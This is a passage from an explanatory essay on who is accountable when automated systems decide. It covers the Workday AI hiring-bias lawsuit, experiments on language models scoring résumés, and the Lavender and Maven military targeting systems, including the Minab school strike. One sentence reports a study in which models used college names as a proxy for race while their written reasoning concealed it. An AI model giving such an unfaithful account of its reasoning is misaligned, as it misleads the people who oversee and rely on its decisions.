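Lin had dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. In July 2024 she accepted his argument that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that this covers an outside company to which employers delegate a traditional task, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company uses people or software to do it.

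She also said that a spreadsheet's maker would not be responsible if an employer used the program to sort applicants by date of birth and discarded everyone over 40, because the program would take no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a supplier that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could bring a claim of intentional discrimination unless the employer knew. Lin concluded that without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation. The law would create this responsibility gap, since the supplier in her example knows what it has done.

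The gap is narrower for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for that without knowing how the tool works. In that case, holding the supplier liable too does not excuse the employer. The EU's highest court similarly gave SCHUFA duties of its own.

Lin ruled against Mobley on two points. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because a supplier can know that its tool has unequal effects without intending them.

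### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI but not recommended. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records Workday's objection that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin replied that the group's size was no reason to withhold notice of the case. More than 15,000 people have joined.

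Members do not have to show that they would have got a job. Lin treated the injury as having to compete on unequal terms. That is enough to ask for an order to stop the practice, though someone who wants damages may have to prove more. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. In July, Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

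The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case to California's civil rights law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the law can apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday is responsible for its own part in the screening, whether or not the employer is liable. Lin also let another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a disability claim, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

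Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the plaintiffs asked in September to represent classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Whether employers really decide

Workday argues that employers make the decisions and its software only evaluates applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's November filings, in which it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". (Palantir likewise denies that its military software was at fault in a strike on a school in Iran.) Workday's website, however, said that the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates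 forward". Recruiters use "disposition" to mean settling what happens to an application.

The case concerns three features, which employers can switch on or off:

- Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement and shows the recruiter a grade of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job.
- Fetch searches an employer's past applicants and suggests some of them for new openings.

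How much these features affect the outcome depends on how the recruiter uses them. Suppose she has 1,000 applications and needs three minutes to read each, or 50 hours in total. If 150 are graded "strong", she can read those in seven and a half hours and may find enough people to interview. She has personally chosen everyone she invites, but the grade alone has eliminated the other 850. Under the British regulator's test, those 850 rejections would be solely automated. A colleague who reads every application and treats the grade as one factor among several would fit Workday's description.

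Nobody outside these companies knows how common each practice is. The November filings give no count of applicants whom the software rejected, and Workday says that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Workday's best argument against a class action is that employers use the software differently. If some recruiters follow the grades and others ignore them, a court may have to examine each job separately to decide whether the employer had handed the decision to the software. The three features also came from two companies, which trained them on different data, so a finding about one may not apply to the others.

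Fetch poses a further difficulty because a past applicant whom it never suggests gets no rejection, so she has no reason to suspect that she missed anything.

### Who could see a pattern

A single employer may be unable to detect even a large bias. Suppose a tool grades 20 per cent of younger applicants "strong" but only 15 per cent of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 40 applicants in each group would expect eight strong grades among the younger applicants and six among the older, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 500 such employers, the expected numbers are 4,000 and 3,000, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

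Someone therefore has to combine the records, but so far nobody has been required to. Workday hosts the data, but its contracts generally bar it from looking at applicants' personal details. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report both points in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. They also report that Workday may keep its own bias tests secret, because its lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice.

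Workday can therefore say publicly that it rigorously tests its products without showing the results to anyone in the case. Maatman and his colleagues advise other companies to arrange their testing in the same way. Confidentiality may encourage companies to test for bias, but it leaves applicants and employers relying on the supplier's word.

The evidence on age is especially thin. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable objection to treating a rejection as proof of bias, but it does not show that the tools are fair, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful anyway. A proper test would compare the success rates of similar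 older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

### How a gap in work history stands in for illness

Workday says that its technology considers only job qualifications, not race, age or disability. Such a tool can still disadvantage disabled people. Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, according to HR Dive, alleges that hiring tools can detect medical leave and patterns typical of treatment and recovery.

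Such a proxy could arise if a model learns from the records of past hires, most of whom had worked without a break, and then gives a lower score to anyone with a long gap. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have had a serious illness and half of them have a gap, compared with a tenth of the other 900. If the tool screens out everyone with a gap, it rejects 50 people who have been ill and 90 who have not. Applicants who have been ill are then five times as likely to be rejected, but an employer looking through the rejections might not notice, because most of the people rejected were never ill.

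Deleting the disability field would not change any of these numbers. Deleting the age field would not hide an applicant's age either, because a graduation year can reveal it. Mobley's résumé lists 1995 as his graduation year, and in 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years to find people over 40 who could join the case. An employer may argue that a gap matters for a particular job, for instance because skills go out of date quickly, but it would have to show this for that job.

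### Experiments on hiring models

Researchers can test for bias without access to an employer's records by changing only the name on a résumé. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, An, Huang and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that signalled race and sex. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar candidates. With a fixed cut-off score for hiring, these differences would change a candidate's chance of getting a job by about one to three percentage points.

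*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested whether instructing language models not to discriminate stops them from doing so. It did in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer race from the name of a college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of it.

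An earlier experiment found bias in the opposite direction on both race and sex. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description, a task much like that of Candidate Skills Match. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of tests and female-associated names in only 11 per cent. The direction of bias appears to depend on the model and the task, so a court cannot tell from these results whether Workday's tools are biased, or against whom. The results do show that hiring models can treat identical qualifications differently, and that someone has to test each tool as employers use it.

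### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the system and the company behind it.

Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, applies the idea to Workday. A recruiter sees the software's recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, and has too many applications to question each one. The record still shows that a human made the decision. Montgomery observes that companies also use the opposite excuse. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about fares, was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held the airline responsible.

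The idea fits an overworked recruiter better than it fits her employer, which chose the software, can switch its features off and can hire more staff. Nobody in this case is suing individual recruiters. The more immediate danger is that applicants will have no one they can effectively sue. If Workday wins because employers make the decisions, applicants may have to sue hundreds of employers separately, each with too few records to reveal a pattern. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) cites two recent cases in which employers defeated discrimination claims without the court deciding whether they had used AI.

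### What regulators ask of employers

British and European regulators can act without waiting for an applicant to prove discrimination. In 2026 the ICO found not only the cursory human review described earlier, but also that employers using automated hiring tools needed to tell candidates more and monitor better for bias. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the ICO expects regular tests and monthly bias reviews, and thinks referring candidates to a supplier's privacy policy is unlikely to be enough.

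This gives the employer a clear duty even when it bought the tool from another company. Telling candidates matters because experts quoted by Boursorama suggest that lawsuits over hiring software may be rare partly because many applicants do not know employers use it. A monthly review will work for a supermarket chain with thousands of applicants but reveal little to a firm with 40. The smaller firm would need its supplier to test the tool across many customers and share the results.

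European data protection authorities have chosen recruitment for joint enforcement in 2027. The AI Act's duties for hiring tools do not begin until that December, so the authorities will have to rely mainly on the GDPR. The GDPR lets them demand personal data from employers and suppliers, including the kind of applicant records that Mobley's lawyers could not get from Workday.

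## Lavender and the selection of people as targets in Gaza

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call revealed the Israeli military's Lavender software. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had told the journalist Yuval Abraham that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the army used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people for bombing and hardly checked the results. The military denies this and says, much as Workday does of its hiring tools, that the software helps and people decide. No outsider has examined the system, so nearly everything known about it comes from anonymous insiders and the military.

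### What the officers described

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) gives an edited version of the officers' account, and *'Lavender'* (AI Incident Database, 2024) reprints most of the original. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and find out when he was there. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it did not know who they were, and there were too many to investigate by hand.

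Lavender was meant to identify militants, using surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned which features were common in the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with the website netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. Such a model is trained with confirmed examples of militants but none of civilians, and treats everyone else as unknown.

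The features are secret. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The features the book suggests include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address.

Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, and they changed it. A senior officer, B., said that on days when targets ran out they attacked at a lower threshold, because their superiors kept demanding more. At its peak the system marked as many as 37,000 people. That figure counts people marked, not people attacked or killed. Some later accounts give the maximum as a minimum. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin writes "at least 37,000" where the officers said "as many as".

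About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, because the two groups have no women in their military wings. B. said that he personally spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. An assessment of the expected civilian deaths still had to follow.

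Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home. Aircraft then bombed the house, usually at night. They used unguided bombs against junior suspects. One officer said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, and another said up to 15. B. recalled that the limit started at 15, dropped to five and later rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, told a US magazine in 2021 that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

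The officers disagreed about how long this lasted. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior suspects took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But others said the army did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, and one said everyone on the lists went into the tracking programs some weeks after that. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and none shows how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

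### The military's account

The Israeli military (IDF) replied that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts must independently verify every target, and commanders must weigh the military gain and the civilian harm for each strike. In June 2024 the military added that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026).

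Much of what the military said is compatible with the officers' account of what they did, because the military was describing what its directives require. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The military's claim that it uses no system to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results, set a threshold, and had used the system in Gaza in May 2021. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the decisions, but he described the kind of prediction that the military later denied using. Unless the military had abandoned that system by 2023, the denial is misleading.

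Later reporting has added witnesses without settling the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September. Sylvia (2025) wrote that nobody could say exactly what the systems do until the military gave access to them, but judged that the military was using AI to speed up and expand its targeting rather than refine it. In a paper published in June 2026, Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock found systematic violations of international law. They relied on journalists' anonymous sources, including Abraham's, and on the technical plausibility of what those sources described.

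The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* reports that the documentary *NAZA* presented 24 Israeli military insiders in September 2026. Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not an independent check on his earlier work. The military's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "blood libel", and The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* reports that military lawyers were considering legal action.

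### What the reported figures imply

If Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of 37,000 people, it wrongly marked 3,700. If every check took 20 seconds, checking the whole list took about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 37,000 hours. A hundred analysts working twelve-hour days could have done that in a month, which would have been difficult in wartime but possible. One officer defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

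The figure of 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 300 people, the true number could be between about 2,400 and 5,000 because of sampling error alone. The sample also provides little evidence about people whom officers added later by lowering the threshold.

According to Abraham, the staff checked whether Lavender had correctly identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas governed Gaza, so a police officer or a ministry clerk could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian. If the staff counted such people as correctly identified, more than 10 per cent of those on the list were not fighters.

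The figure of 3,700 is also not a death toll. The army did not necessarily attack everyone it marked, and the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on other people. The limit of 15 to 20 civilian deaths per junior suspect was a maximum, so some strikes may have killed fewer. Rehak's estimate that 100 targets would mean at least 1,500 civilian deaths may therefore be too high.

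### Searching for a small minority

An error rate as low as 10 per cent is difficult to achieve when fighters are a small part of the population. As a hypothetical example, not an estimate of Lavender's performance, suppose that 30,000 of 2.2 million people are fighters, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Everyone else | Total |
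|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30,000 | 2,170,000 | 2,200,000 |
| Flagged | 27,000 | 21,700 | 48,700 |

About 55 per cent of the people flagged are fighters (27,000 of 48,700). The test correctly clears 99 of every 100 civilians, but there are so many civilians that it still wrongly flags about 21,700 of them, nearly as many as the fighters it finds. For 90 per cent of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 3,000 civilians, or about one in 720.

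A commander told that a test is "90 per cent accurate" therefore needs to know what the percentage measures. This test catches 90 per cent of fighters, but nearly half the people it flags are civilians. The 90 per cent reported for Lavender came from checking people it had marked, so it is comparable to the 55 per cent here, the share of flagged people who are fighters (the positive predictive value in the Dutch fraud example). The calculation gives a reason to ask how the staff arrived at the officers' figure, though it does not refute that figure.

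Lowering the threshold increases the share of civilians among the people flagged. Suppose the test now flags 95 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of everyone else. That adds 1,500 fighters and 21,700 civilians, so only about 6 per cent of the newly flagged people are fighters. If B. is right that officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets, the people they added were probably much less likely to be militants than those already on the list.

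British police have had a similar problem when searching crowds for wanted faces. *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a post by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from police forces. On average, 95 per cent of the matches were wrong. Poor recognition of some faces may be one cause, but even a good system will produce mostly false matches if hardly anyone in the crowd is wanted.

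### Whom the errors fall on

Lavender was more likely to wrongly mark some people than others. Someone who had worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that its training examples of operatives included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on such examples treats a civil defence worker's pattern of calls as a sign of being an operative, and may then mark other civilians who communicate in the same way. Checking a sample of the results will not reveal this fault if the checkers use the same loose definition.

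The check on sex made men the default suspects, because it could spare a woman whom the software had marked by mistake but not a civilian man. Sex is also very weak evidence that someone is a fighter. In the example above, if all 30,000 fighters and half the population are male, knowing that someone is male raises the chance from 1.4 to 2.7 per cent. One officer said that the system had also marked some minors.

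International humanitarian law prohibits adverse distinction, treating people worse because of their sex, race, religion or similar characteristics. Bode and Bhila argue that bias can be unlawful on this ground even if nobody intended it, and give the example of a system whose developers assume that any devout Muslim is an extremist. The check that a target was male is a less clear case, because the armed groups do consist of men, and the stronger objection to it is that there was no other check.

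Lavender sometimes wrongly marked people who used a device that had once belonged to a militant, or who had the same name and nickname as one. B. said that most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family. The check on the target's sex could not catch these mistakes because the phone's new user was also male.

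War makes a phone an even poorer proxy for its owner. People who flee their homes lose phones, lend them to relatives and move repeatedly. If Lavender counts frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, as the Unit 8200 commander's book recommends, bombing and evacuation orders will make civilians look more like militants. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns that armed groups also change their behaviour to deceive their enemies, so training data soon go out of date.

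The ICRC also warns that such systems may not account for how people with disabilities behave in war, or for civilians who legitimately carry weapons, such as police. The intelligence officers' testimony does not show how Lavender treated disabled people, but they might be at greater risk. Someone who relies on a relative to make calls may appear to have that relative's contacts. Someone who can rarely leave the house is also more likely to be inside when the army bombs it to kill a relative, even if the software has identified the target correctly.

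### Why errors stay hidden after a strike

In the civil cases, the people wrongly flagged supplied much of the evidence of the system's errors. Robodebt recipients produced payslips, and Amsterdam's investigators could see when an applicant had done nothing wrong. An air strike may kill the man who could have explained why he had the phone, along with the relatives who could have confirmed his explanation. Sharkey points out that clear information about whether the dead were legitimate targets is rarely available in a conflict.

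Israel has also used facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza. According to the Lieber Institute, whistleblowers said that it had misidentified civilians as wanted militants, which led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. These errors did serious harm, but they could be discovered because the people were still alive to answer questions.

The army's own records may also hide errors. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a 2026 report by Turkey's state broadcaster, which is openly hostile to Israel, summarises a further investigation by +972. It says that when the army killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, the records would show no mistakes. A model trained on them would become more confident in its errors, much as the Dutch childcare model could learn from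 officials' unfair corrections. There is no public evidence that the army retrained Lavender in this way.

An army can estimate a targeting system's error rate before it strikes by having analysts investigate a random sample of marked people from scratch, without seeing their scores. The Israeli army reportedly checked a sample once. It would have needed to do so again whenever officers changed the score threshold for marking people or large numbers of people fled their homes.

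### When a person's status is in doubt

International humanitarian law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status (Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 50). Israel has not joined the protocol, but customary law binds it to the underlying duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Stop Killer Robots says that ranking a whole population as potential targets conflicts with the presumption of civilian status, and calls the ranking digital dehumanisation.

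The presumption of civilian status does not define how much doubt is too much, and it can't require certainty, because no army has it. But it protects each person individually. One officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically", so it was acceptable to attack without being sure about a particular man as long as the system was usually right. That standard measures accuracy across the whole list. A man who scores just above the threshold may be far less likely to be a fighter than the average person on the list, and the presumption requires the attacker to consider the evidence about him.

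The best defence of the statistical approach is that human analysts make mistakes too. B. said he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If analysts working by hand were wrong about more than one target in ten, Lavender would have made each choice more reliable, but nobody has published the figures needed to compare their error rates. The total number of mistakes also matters. In earlier wars the list contained only a few dozen people, so analysts could not have made 3,700 mistakes even if they had been wrong about everyone on it.

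Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, however accurate their software is. The ICRC considers relying solely on one system's output unlikely to satisfy the law. Andersin goes further and argues that checking only the target's sex can never comply with the duty to distinguish, even if officers did so only occasionally. She is right if the officers' account is accurate, because being male is hardly evidence of being a fighter. Her criticism does not apply if analysts carried out the independent examinations that the military describes.

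The Israeli military considers any member of Hamas's military wing a lawful target, whatever his rank, and one of Abraham's sources agreed. But rank matters for proportionality, because killing a junior member brings less military gain and so justifies less harm to civilians. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior suspect would replace the judgement that the law requires for each attack. The military denies that it assessed proportionality by category.

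If the man is not a fighter, killing him and those around him brings no military gain. But commanders are judged under the law on what they knew before the strike, so an honest mistake can be lawful. Civilians' protection therefore depends heavily on how carefully someone checks the target beforehand.

### How much the officers decided

Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon; people approved the targets and chose the bombs. In the netzpolitik.org interview, Woodcock places it early in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Its results go to other systems and eventually to pilots, artillery crews or ground troops.

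Critics think this difference may be slight in practice. The ICRC warns that when software combines several steps of analysis into one output, the human may be left only to approve or refuse it. The officers said they did not have to see the intelligence behind a name, spent seconds on each name and had to treat the result much like an order. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". This process falls well short of human review as defined earlier, and the British data protection regulator would call a job rejection made this way solely automated.

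But people still made the most important decisions. They chose to pursue junior members in their homes, changed the threshold, set the number of civilians they were prepared to kill and dropped the fuller checks. Commanders could reverse any of these choices, and when they lowered the limit to five civilians, B. found it much harder to attack. Another officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

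For this reason, Lavender does not create a responsibility gap in the strict sense. An investigator with access to the military's files could probably find out who approved the use of the lists and who set the limits. So far the army has mostly investigated itself. According to TRT Haber's summary of the +972 investigation, by August 2026 the army had examined about 150 cases, out of tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had faced trial.

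## Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is software that US forces use to choose, plan and order strikes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Planners had used Maven to prepare the day's targets. US records still listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

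Lavender scored people, but the mistake at Minab was about a building, and the children inside had no score or file. The case is closer to the South African grant checks, in which officials relied on out-of-date databases. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. The project's image-recognition models pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Google was an early partner but pulled out after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, and the data company Palantir took over. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, said these models had helped to find targets for a night of strikes in Iraq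 and Syria. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

The Maven Smart System is the platform Palantir built around the models. It puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted communications on one screen. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who has written a book about the project, compares it to Google Earth. Possible targets are dots on a map, each with details such as coordinates, what stands there and whether it is friendly or hostile. Military Times reports that the system classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles plans for strikes. It can also suggest targets, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, on the news site Semafor. People approve the strikes, so Maven is a decision-support system.

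Maven's main attraction is speed. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in Iran in two weeks. If that person worked twelve hours every day, they spent about five minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other staff gather the intelligence and review the targets. But officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

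Maven's image recognition identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In bad conditions, Maven identified less than 30 per cent correctly. These figures have little relevance to Minab, because the building was a fixed site that had been in the records for years, and nobody needed software to find it.

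### How a school stayed in the target records

In 2013 the building stood inside the Guards' compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between it and the compound, and a separate entrance for the school. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website and was active on social media. In December 2025, two months before the strike, images showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek report on the American broadcaster's findings.

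An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and left a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, and nobody passed the remark on to commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. These details come from people familiar with the inquiry, whom Bloomberg interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

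The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on staff typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, described MIDB's deficiencies as long-standing. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Both are now in use, but MIDB is still the authoritative source for targets and for the lists of places that forces must not strike.

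Staff could not update every record before the war. According to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites until later. That order made sense for finding missile launchers, but it tends to leave the records most in need of correction until last, because a base that has become a school no longer does anything threatening.

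Old imagery explains only part of the failure. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery that had not been updated in seven years, which would date it to about 2019. The fence and the playground were there by then. A reviewer could have seen the change by comparing that imagery with a picture from 2013, but would have had less reason to question the naval base label after looking at only one picture.

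### The last days before the strike

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says staff had to assess and approve the targets within days because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before.

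*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of those days. Staff loaded the site into Maven with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials in the inquiry said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from.

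CNN's sources, however, said that the system used to develop targets did warn that some records were years old and needed checking. They said a senior officer had to approve any site with such a warning before it could go on the strike list, and that senior commanders gave this approval for "expediency". If so, staff who were waiting for software to warn them missed or dismissed a warning that already existed. Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the staff worked in another, but nobody has said publicly whether Maven displayed them.

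Two other checks might have caught the mistake. Under US doctrine, a commander can order "target vetting", in which officials look at new images and at any disagreement about what a site is. The process is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a war. CENTCOM vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started this process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

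The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, which was not compulsory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts.

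Counts of the dead differ. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 teachers. In a July letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that at least 175 people died, including about 120 children. Some reports give 168 as the total number of dead rather than the number of children, so part of the disagreement may come from confusing the two.

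### Whether the software was at fault

Semafor's sources, who included former military officers, blamed people. They said intelligence staff missed the changes in the images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have prevented it. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with the old records, the haste and the cuts. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

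These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false record and failed to correct it. The over-reliance described by officials cited by Bloomberg came later, and would help explain why nobody noticed the error. It is unclear whether a slower process would have found it. The records were poor before Maven existed. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. Staff began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. A comparable update for Iran could not have been completed in a few days, with or without AI.

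Striking faster also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. If one record in 200 is badly wrong, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every four days, and after the first it can stop and check the rest. A force that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day will hit about five wrong ones before anyone can learn from the mistake. Maven helped the military act on far more old records at once than staff could verify, although it did not cause the error in the Minab record.

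Nobody has established that a machine chose the school as a target. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, but people had recorded it as a base, had made the Guards' navy a priority, and approved the list. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry. How Maven ranked the site and what the approving officer saw on the screen are also unknown.

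The strike was therefore not a solely automated decision. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review each target, and the officials found high confidence in the military label at every stage. Having several reviewers gave less protection than it seems to. If five people check a target independently and each would miss an error one time in five, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if all five consult the same false record, they are likely to make the same mistake. The reviewers had the authority to remove the target, but apparently not the information or the time that full human review requires.

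### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and considered it clearly identifiable as civilian. In the same report, the mission accused Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters.

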